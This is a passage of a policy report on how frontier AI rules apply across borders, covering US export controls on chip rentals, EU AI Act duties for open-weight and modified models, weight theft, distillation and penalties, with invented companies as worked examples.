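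Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a gentler response. Finke assumes that NATO countries and China sign a treaty limiting training compute and press other states to join. If a non-member obtained enough chips to catch up, members could leave the treaty. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. A member that gave notice on the day the non-member started building would be free to train larger models by the time the data centre opened.

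Finke's plan is less likely to start a war, but it could bring down the treaty, since one member's exit would give others a reason to leave. The trade restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues are easier to defend than its provisions on force, because countries can often refuse to sell to a non-member without claiming that it has broken the treaty.

### Whether to call it non-compliance

Some people may object to calling an activity non-compliance when no rule forbids it. A regulator that uses the word for Calder accuses the company of breaking a duty it never had. Calder could also lose business, because a bank or customer may not ask what kind of non-compliance the regulator meant. Small-scale fishers face a similar problem with the label "IUU" (illegal, unreported and unregulated). Companies also have less reason to obey the law if they get the same label either way.

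Regulators still need to keep track of dangerous activity that no law covers yet. If they record only breaches, they may not hear about a model like Calder's until it causes harm. The FAO's plan on illegal fishing includes unregulated fishing for a similar reason, although under the plan some of it needs no response.

The objection is right that "non-compliant" is the wrong word for Calder, but officials can still study the company's model, warn the public about it and propose a law to cover it. They can also criticise a state that stays out of a treaty to profit from other countries' restraint. That criticism is political, and officials should not present it as a finding that the state's companies broke the law.

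## Chips and computing power that cross borders

Calder trained and sold its model in one country, so only that country's law mattered. But chips from one country may sit in a data centre in a second, where a company from a third rents them to train a model that it sells in a fourth.

| Place | What its law can control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips come from | Who may receive them, and sometimes who may use them | US export controls |
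| Where the data centre stands | Imports, electricity use and, if there is an AI law, training | Malaysia's planned disclosure rules |
| Where the customer is based | How the developer manages and reports risk | SB 53, for a Californian company |
| Where the model is sold | What the provider must do to enter the market | The EU AI Act |

US export law has the longest reach of these. It covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan because they depend on US technology. It still covers them after a foreign manufacturer has built them into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers also need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

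Local rules on data centres cover much less. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government would then know how much hardware is running, but not what anyone is training on it.

### Why a rental is harder to control than a shipment

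A shipment of chips has a sender, a recipient and customs papers, and officials can stop it at a border. When a customer rents chips remotely, the chips stay where they are, and the customer sends data and instructions over the internet and receives a trained model. BIS, the US export control agency, used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider was not sending the user "any commodity, software, or technology" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Cloud companies had operated on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

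In November 2026 BIS used its controls on chips to regulate the rental of computing power. US export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer", so BIS requires a licence when a data centre starts using its chips for a restricted purpose, even if the chips have not moved. This fits the definition fairly well, but the law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, partly because the agency had backed a bill that would give it power over remote access. BIS could reply that it already had the power and wanted Congress to remove any doubt.

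Enforcement abroad is also harder. The Malaysian owner of a data centre may have no property in the United States, so BIS would struggle to collect a fine. Its best threat is to block the next delivery of chips, which will worry a growing company more than one that already has all the chips it needs.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia without triggering the licence requirement that would apply to the same chips in Malaysia. US officials can, however, subpoena the data centre in Virginia.

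### US policy from January 2025 to December 2026

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with conditions depending on the destination, the amount of computing power and the recipient's security (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026)). It also covered some model weights. In May 2025, under President Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies were then unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance.

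The next change made exports easier. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider applications case by case. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H200 this is

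1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so it qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. Exporters must also show that US customers will not go short and have an independent US laboratory test the chips. The volume they send to China cannot exceed half of what they sell of the same product in the United States.

The rule on rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), added up across all the chips those companies can use at one site or at several linked sites. This equals 758 H100 chips, by National Law Review's calculation, or five of Nvidia's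 GB200 racks. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, 758 chips would take about 380 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. A Chinese company that stays below the US threshold would therefore need more than a year to train a model that reaches the EU's, unless it rents from several unconnected data centres.

BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems if the supplier reports it. Under this exemption, a social media company could rent chips to rank videos but not to train a chatbot.

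The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

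Congress is considering several related bills. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly authorise BIS to license remote access and penalise violations. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in changes to chip export rules, and the White House has added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act is meant to detect chips diverted after a legal sale.

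| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026 |
| Case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China | Available since January 2026, but Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips |
| BIS rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026; the Senate has not passed it |
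| AI Overwatch Act and Chip Security Act | Not yet law; congressional leaders have agreed to put both in the annual defence bill |

The last row is based on unnamed sources. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the final approval needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the measures she lists. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to start again.

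It is also unclear how much tracking the Chip Security Act will require. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not force companies to install location tracking and let the Commerce Department waive some requirements. But a congressional press release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the act mandates location verification. In December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also described a requirement that chipmakers track their chips. The final defence bill should settle the question.

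### Chinese companies that rented chips abroad

The best-documented case is INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth up to $100 million. The 32 server racks have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold. The Indonesian operator bought the racks only after finding its Chinese customer.

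Telepolis reports that Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in South-East Asia. The US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in data centres in East Asia (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*).

Whether these arrangements were lawful at the time depends on how the phrase "for an entity" is read. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips are "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Most of the industry took this to mean that a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips but not buy its own. BIS now maintains that the phrase always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It tells companies that broke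 this requirement to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The old guidance on cloud services and BIS's support for new legislation both suggested that renting was legal. A US court may accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule, but under a 2019 Supreme Court decision it generally should not when that reading unfairly surprises companies.

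BIS has a better case than this history suggests, because the guidance covered selling computing services, while the 2023 rule covered shipping hardware. If a supplier sent servers to Indonesia knowing that one Chinese company would use nearly all of them, it is natural to say they were "for" that company. The argument is much weaker if a data centre already had the chips and found a Chinese customer a year later.

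INF Tech's deal is therefore the most doubtful of the three. If the company used more than half of the data centre's capacity, the companies that supplied the chips may have needed a licence. The Alibaba and ByteDance rentals were probably lawful if each company was one customer among many, but the reports do not say how much capacity each used. The allegation against Moonshot is too vague to classify.

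If a rental of this kind was lawful, it was avoidance, because it gave a Chinese company the computing power that the export ban was meant to deny it. If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, the supplier committed a breach, but a supplier that relied on the published guidance did not deliberately evade the rule. Such a supplier may reduce its penalty by reporting itself, but it would have to admit that it broke a rule it thought did not apply.

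Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

### One training run under four laws

Ingram, an invented developer, is based in country A and has no owners in China or any other embargoed country. It rents 5,000 H100 chips in country B from Jarrow, a data centre company with a US parent. The United States is therefore country C. The chips run for 80 days at 40% of their peak speed:

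5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 80 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Ingram then sells access to the model in France without notifying the European Commission. Neither A nor B has an AI law. The last column of the table shows what would change if a Chinese company owned Ingram.

| Place | Ingram as described | Ingram with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| C, the United States: export law | Lawful | Jarrow needs a licence, because 5,000 chips come to about 79 million TPP |
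| B: the data centre | Outside any regime | Outside any regime |
| A: Ingram's base | Outside any regime | Outside any regime |
| EU: the market | Unreported activity | Unreported activity |

The first answer assumes that the chips reached B legally. If B were Malaysia, Jarrow could receive them without a licence because its parent is American, as long as the supplier filed its monthly reports. Having a US parent does not bring Jarrow under California's SB 53, which applies to whoever trains the model.

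Jarrow would be responsible for the licence in the last column, although Ingram might be at fault. If Ingram had hidden its Chinese parent behind a holding company in A, that would be deliberate evasion, and Jarrow could have broken US law without knowing it. The Commission still would not know why its own notice was missing, because Ingram might have deceived Jarrow about its owners but simply overlooked the EU rule.

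The Commission would also have trouble proving how much compute the model took. Ingram's records are in A and Jarrow's are in B, and neither country has a duty to hand them over. But the AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU before it sells a general-purpose model there. The Commission can send its questions to that representative and restrict the model if Ingram ignores them. Failing to appoint a representative would be another breach, and much easier to prove than the amount of training compute.

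### Customer checks by cloud companies

The US rule relies on chip suppliers to find out who rents computing power from their customers. A supplier must obtain information about how a data centre checks its renters, including whether people or companies in China or another embargoed country own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients that they may need a licence if their use of the chips changes.

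These checks can reveal the renter's name, its owners and the number of chips it uses. In Ingram's case, they would expose a Chinese parent company unless someone had hidden it well. They would not reveal the missing EU notice, because nobody at Jarrow has to ask where Ingram plans to sell its model.

The checks impose burdens that are hard to measure. A data centre must give a supplier confidential information about its customers, and a small operator may have no staff who can trace ownership through several countries. The supplier also has a reason not to check thoroughly, since it earns money only if the sale goes ahead. BIS's presumption about silence reduces this problem, but a false answer that looks complete could still pass the checks.

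Renters can also go through intermediaries. BIS says the rule applies when a supplier has reason to know that an apparently unconnected customer is training a model for a Chinese company. But checking who owns the customer would not reveal that arrangement. Investigators would need the contract between the two companies, or evidence of who received the finished model.

Nvidia has adopted a simpler test. It will not sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports, citing CNBC. This resembles BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but it can give a very different result from the new threshold. Suppose that each of two data centres rents H100 chips to a single Chinese company:

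| Chips in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | TPP | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 11 million | Yes | No |

The larger data centre passes Nvidia's test even though it supplies more than five times the new computing-power threshold. A supplier that checks only the percentage could miss the customers that matter most.

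### Location checks on the chips

A location check tests whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, allowing for the return journey. A chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, in less than about 25 milliseconds.

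A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because a busy network also causes delays. If a chip doesn't reply at all, someone may have smuggled it, or it may be switched off or broken. An inspector would have to visit to find out, and there would be good reason to do so if a few hundred chips all stopped replying in the same week.

The method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100, so it may not need new hardware. Someone would still have to run the trusted servers and follow up on failed checks, and foreign buyers may worry about what else a US tracking system could do. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, which suggests that it considers the burden acceptable.

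Location checks would have missed every rental described here. INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia, where the operator said they were, and Ingram's stayed in Jarrow's data centre. Location checks address smuggling, so requiring them through the Chip Security Act would not make up for weak checks on who rents the chips.

### Sharing data between regulators

US officials will soon have some of the evidence the Commission would need about Ingram. The monthly reports on chips sent to US-owned recipients in the five countries must list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product and the quantity. If B were one of those countries, BIS could learn from the reports that Jarrow had received 5,000 H100s.

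The number of chips alone would not show whether Ingram had reached the EU threshold, because 80 days of training could use anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% of peak speed to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. The Commission would need B's help to get the billing and electricity records that could narrow the range.

Confidentiality rules limit such exchanges. US law restricts the release of export licensing information, partly to protect trade secrets. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements, but the AI Office and BIS do not appear to have one.

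BIS needs to know who controls Ingram and would have little reason to investigate a company from a friendly country, while the AI Office needs to know how much compute went into the model, whoever owns the company. Countries such as Malaysia have more reason to cooperate with BIS because it considers their help with enforcement when it reviews licences for chips going there. The EU could seek similar help by offering to share what it learns about models trained in those countries' data centres.

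## Model weights that cross borders

Ingram's rented chips stayed in one data centre, where an inspector could count them. The weights they produced could be in ten countries by the next morning. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries 10^10 bits per second can copy it in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds

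or about 13 minutes. The copy costs almost nothing and the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, whereas a stolen server leaves a gap in a rack.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers. Officials therefore have to ask who holds each copy and how they got it, because one company may have downloaded a model lawfully while another bought the identical file from a thief.

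### When a downloadable model is on the EU market

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity. It can do so through a download, an API, a cloud service or a chatbot, whether or not users pay. If a company in Seoul uploads weights to a public repository for download in the EU, the provider is the company, not the hosting site.

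The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and it has promised to update them as technology and the market change.

The European Commission applies the safety duties for models above 10^25 FLOP to open-weight models too. Some of these duties are hard to perform when anyone can download the weights. The provider must keep assessing the model's risks and report serious incidents, but it cannot see what people do with their own copies.

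Below that threshold, many models that companies advertise as "open" would not qualify for the open-source exemption. According to the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. A provider also loses the exemption if people can use the model only on the provider's own website, with paid advertisements.

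A developer can also become an EU provider through another company's sale. Suppose it supplies a model to an app maker in Canada, which builds the model into a product and sells that product in Spain. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market, with the original developer as its provider, unless the developer has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If it has, the app maker becomes the provider.

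Some existing licences probably do not prevent a developer from counting as the provider of its model in the EU. Meta's terms for its multimodal Llama 4 models deny a licence to companies based in the EU, but they expressly allow people there to use products that contain the models. If an American company sold such a product in the EU, Meta would probably still be the model's provider on the Commission's reading.

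### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Companies often download a model and train it further. The Commission does not want each of them to take on a provider's duties, so it looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it asks whether

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used for the original model

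The test is relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

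A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to make the modifier a provider.

Compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using one chip and less than $200. A company that did this to a frontier model would fall far below the one-third line. The Commission could still treat the company as the provider, because the line is only indicative and the change in systemic risk might be significant. But the company would have little warning.

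The threshold also misses gradual changes. If three companies in a row each add 20% of the original compute, the final model has had 60% more training, but no company has crossed the threshold. A better test would compare what the model does before and after the change. The collection that includes Erben and colleagues' study contains a proposal for such a test, but running it would cost a small company more than checking a compute bill.

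### A licence that excludes the EU

Kelham, an invented developer outside the EU, trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its licence forbids anyone to use or distribute the model in the EU, alone or inside another product. Lindow, a software company in Rotterdam, downloads it anyway. Lindow trains it further with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and sells European law firms a research assistant built on the result. The one-third line is

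2 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP

so Lindow is below it. Lindow's lawyers might conclude that it has no duties as a model provider, but they would be answering the wrong question. The one-third line determines whether modifying a model makes Lindow a provider. Lindow becomes one by a different route, because it has put a model on the EU market that the original developer had clearly kept out.

Kelham therefore has no obligations under the AI Act for this model. Lindow has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. It also needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Selling without notifying the Commission would be unreported activity, or deliberate evasion if Lindow knew that it had to notify. Lindow has also broken Kelham's licence, but that is a private dispute, and Kelham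 would have to sue to enforce the licence.

| Change to the facts | Kelham | Lindow |
|---|---|---|
| None | No duties for this model | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| The licence allows use in the EU | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Duties for its product only |
| The same, and Lindow adds 7 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider of the original model | Provider of the modified model, also with systemic risk |
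| The licence allows EU use, but Lindow cannot learn or estimate Kelham's compute | Provider of the original model | Provider of the modified model, because the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Lindow could challenge the result in the first row. The guidelines' passage on excluded markets describes a company that receives the model outside the EU market, but Lindow downloaded it in Rotterdam. The guidelines also count uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. Lindow could argue that Kelham did this by leaving the file where Europeans could reach it. The Commission would probably answer that the Act covers supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", and that Kelham had forbidden both. That seems the better reading, but it would be less convincing if Kelham had advertised the model in Europe or knowingly helped European users.

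The result is also awkward in practice, because Lindow can hardly summarise Kelham's training data, which it never saw, and the guidelines do not explain how it should. The heaviest duties fall on the company that knows less about the model. But Kelham did what it could to stay out of Europe, and Lindow could have chosen a model whose developer accepted EU duties. The Commission can also inspect and fine a company in Rotterdam much more easily than one abroad.

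### The rise and fall of the US control on closed weights

The United States has tried to treat weights as an export. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new entry in its list of controlled items, numbered 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three exclusions:

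- models with published weights;
- closed models built on published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher;
- closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful published model.

The last exclusion let any developer in the world loosen the control. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have applied to any closed model trained with less. This makes sense if the published model is more capable, because restricting weaker models would then achieve little, but more compute does not guarantee a more capable model.

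The rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed an American licence to transfer its own model to another company in China. BIS would have had great difficulty detecting such a transfer, let alone punishing it.

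When BIS wrote the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria, and it never enforced the control on model weights, known as 4E091. In May 2025, it announced that it would not apply the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the weights control. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that 4E091 had "effectively been removed". A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was a rule that should have gone to Congress before taking effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original controls were still legally in force and warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case.

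A company that exported controlled weights in that period may therefore have committed an open breach. It would be hard to call this deliberate evasion, because the regulator had publicly told exporters it would not enforce the rule.

BIS formally deleted 4E091 on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. US law therefore has no general licence requirement for frontier model weights exported after that date, though it controls many of the chips that run the models. A company in Virginia could need a licence to ship servers to Malaysia, but not to send the weights that will run on them. Sanctions and restrictions on military uses still apply. BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that it needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

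### Access to a hosted model

The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the risk that people would divert the models.

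The letter applied even if no weights left Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a hosted model probably isn't an export. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. But the rule on releases to foreigners within the United States does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from one.

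*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority for the order "plausible". The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because giving someone the weights is probably a release. For customers who only type questions, the essay has the better argument. A company sued over the letter on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule.

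The ban also did little to prevent access to similar abilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai released the weights of new models in the same week, though it concedes that this does not prove those models were as good as Mythos. If they were somewhat weaker, the ban may have slightly delayed access to abilities like those of Mythos, but it also cut off American customers.

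### Stolen weights

A faulty update at Farrow, the Californian developer, let any of 40 engineers acting alone copy the company's model weights, though none did. Suppose one of them had copied the weights and sold them to a company in Calder's country, which has no AI law.

The engineer has probably stolen a trade secret, which is a US federal crime. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft over files about the company's AI chips and data centre software. Prosecutors can use the same law against someone who steals weights. The AI statutes regulate developers, and none makes it an offence for an employee to steal a model.

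The theft worsens the consequences of Farrow's open breach but is not a second failure to follow its framework. California still requires no incident report unless someone is killed or hurt. If Farrow sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice, it must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. Missing that deadline would count as unreported activity, or as deliberate evasion if a manager told staff to keep the theft from the AI Office.

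A developer that has not signed the code could dispute that it must report a theft of weights. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and stolen weights may not have caused any harm yet. The Commission could fix this in its next guidelines by stating that a theft of frontier weights is reportable even if no harm has resulted.

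The theft of a model's weights does not prove that its developer broke the law. The AI Act requires "adequate" protection, and a foreign intelligence service may get past defences that would stop everyone else. Investigators should find out how the thief got in, because a break-in that used a password from a shared spreadsheet suggests negligence, while one that used a previously unknown flaw in common software does not.

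A company may have some duties while developing a model, including protecting its weights, at least if it later sells the model in the EU. The European Commission considers a model's life to start with its main training run and expects providers to secure the model, where appropriate, throughout that life.

The buyer in Calder's country has no AI duties there, but Farrow could sue the buyer over the trade secret if the buyer knew the weights were stolen. If the buyer sold the model in Paris under its own name, it would not fit the Act's definition of a provider well, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission could argue by analogy with excluded markets that, because Farrow never agreed to this sale, a buyer that built the stolen model into a product should be responsible for the model, as Lindow is.

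### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without touching its weights. In distillation, it sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at an assumed 2,000 per exchange |
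|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | 6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 26 billion |

Critics, including Elon Musk, replied that Anthropic had itself taken training data without permission. In 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. That makes Anthropic an unsympathetic victim, but it does not show that Anthropic's accusation is false.

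How much the three developers gained is a more important question. Even MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would be less than 0.2% of a training set the size of Halden's, which had 15 trillion. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason or write code. The number of exchanges alone is therefore not enough to determine how much of a rival's ability came from Claude. Anthropic linked the accounts to the developers using technical records that outsiders cannot fully check.

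If the accusation is true, the developers broke Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude's answers to train competing models and bar access from China. Using false identities could also be fraud. It is less clear whether the developers broke trade secret law, which generally allows a company to work out how a rival's product was made by studying it, but not to get access by deception. Anthropic can close the accounts, but collecting damages from a company in China would be much harder.

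None of this breaks a frontier AI law by itself. SB 53 does not regulate where a developer gets its training data, and the AI Act does not forbid distillation. In this report's terms, the copying falls outside any AI regime, even if it breaches a contract.

Selling the resulting model in Europe could change that. The official template for training data summaries covers synthetic data, including data from distillation, and the models that produced it. If MiniMax trained a new model on Claude's answers, sold it in the EU and left this out of its summary, the omission would count as unreported activity. The Commission could require an accurate summary without deciding whether MiniMax had cheated Anthropic.

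Export law could apply to individual answers from a model. Just Security warns that a user in a restricted country might get a US model to produce missile guidance code or designs for radar parts. Such an answer could be controlled technology regardless of the rules on weights, and the company that supplied it might have exported it without a licence. The export rules were not written to cover a rival that collects millions of ordinary coding answers.

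Distillation also makes compute thresholds less reliable. Erben and colleagues list synthetic data from other models as one reason training compute has become a weaker guide to ability. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, improve it with answers from a much larger one and remain below the EU threshold. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate the model.

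## Matching the penalty to the kind of breach

The European Commission can impose the same maximum fine on a provider that leaves Claude's answers out of its training data summary, whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. California's SB 53 also sets one maximum penalty for honest and dishonest breaches. US export law ties penalties much more closely to a company's conduct.

### What each law allows

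| Law | Maximum penalty | What affects the amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nature, gravity and duration of the breach; the provider's commitments |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Repetition |
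| US export control, civil | About $374,000 (2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | Intent, repetition, harm, cooperation and self-disclosure |
| US export control, criminal | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Only wilful violations count |

Under the EU's cap of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, companies with a turnover below €500 million face a higher maximum fine as a share of turnover than larger ones. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it.

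The European Commission's copy of Article 101 of the AI Act does not list cooperation or earlier breaches among the factors for setting a model provider's fine. Article 99, which covers most other AI businesses, lists both, along with intent and whether the company reported the breach itself. The Commission could consider the same facts as part of a breach's "gravity", but a model provider can't rely on that.

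Under another tier of the Act, companies that engage in prohibited practices, such as offering "nudification" apps, can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives a lower tier of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities. Many AI businesses therefore face a lower maximum fine for misleading authorities than for the breach they might be hiding, while model providers face a maximum of 3% for either.

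SB 53 penalizes large developers for four kinds of breach, which Morrison Foerster lists as failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and departing from the company's own framework. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. For Arden, which earns $1 billion a year, $1 million is less than nine hours' revenue.

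An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it capped them at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. Larger projects would face larger penalties, but a company that falsified its compute records, as Arden did, might also reduce its fine.

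The independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 could matter as much as the fines, because an auditor may find breaches that the state would miss.

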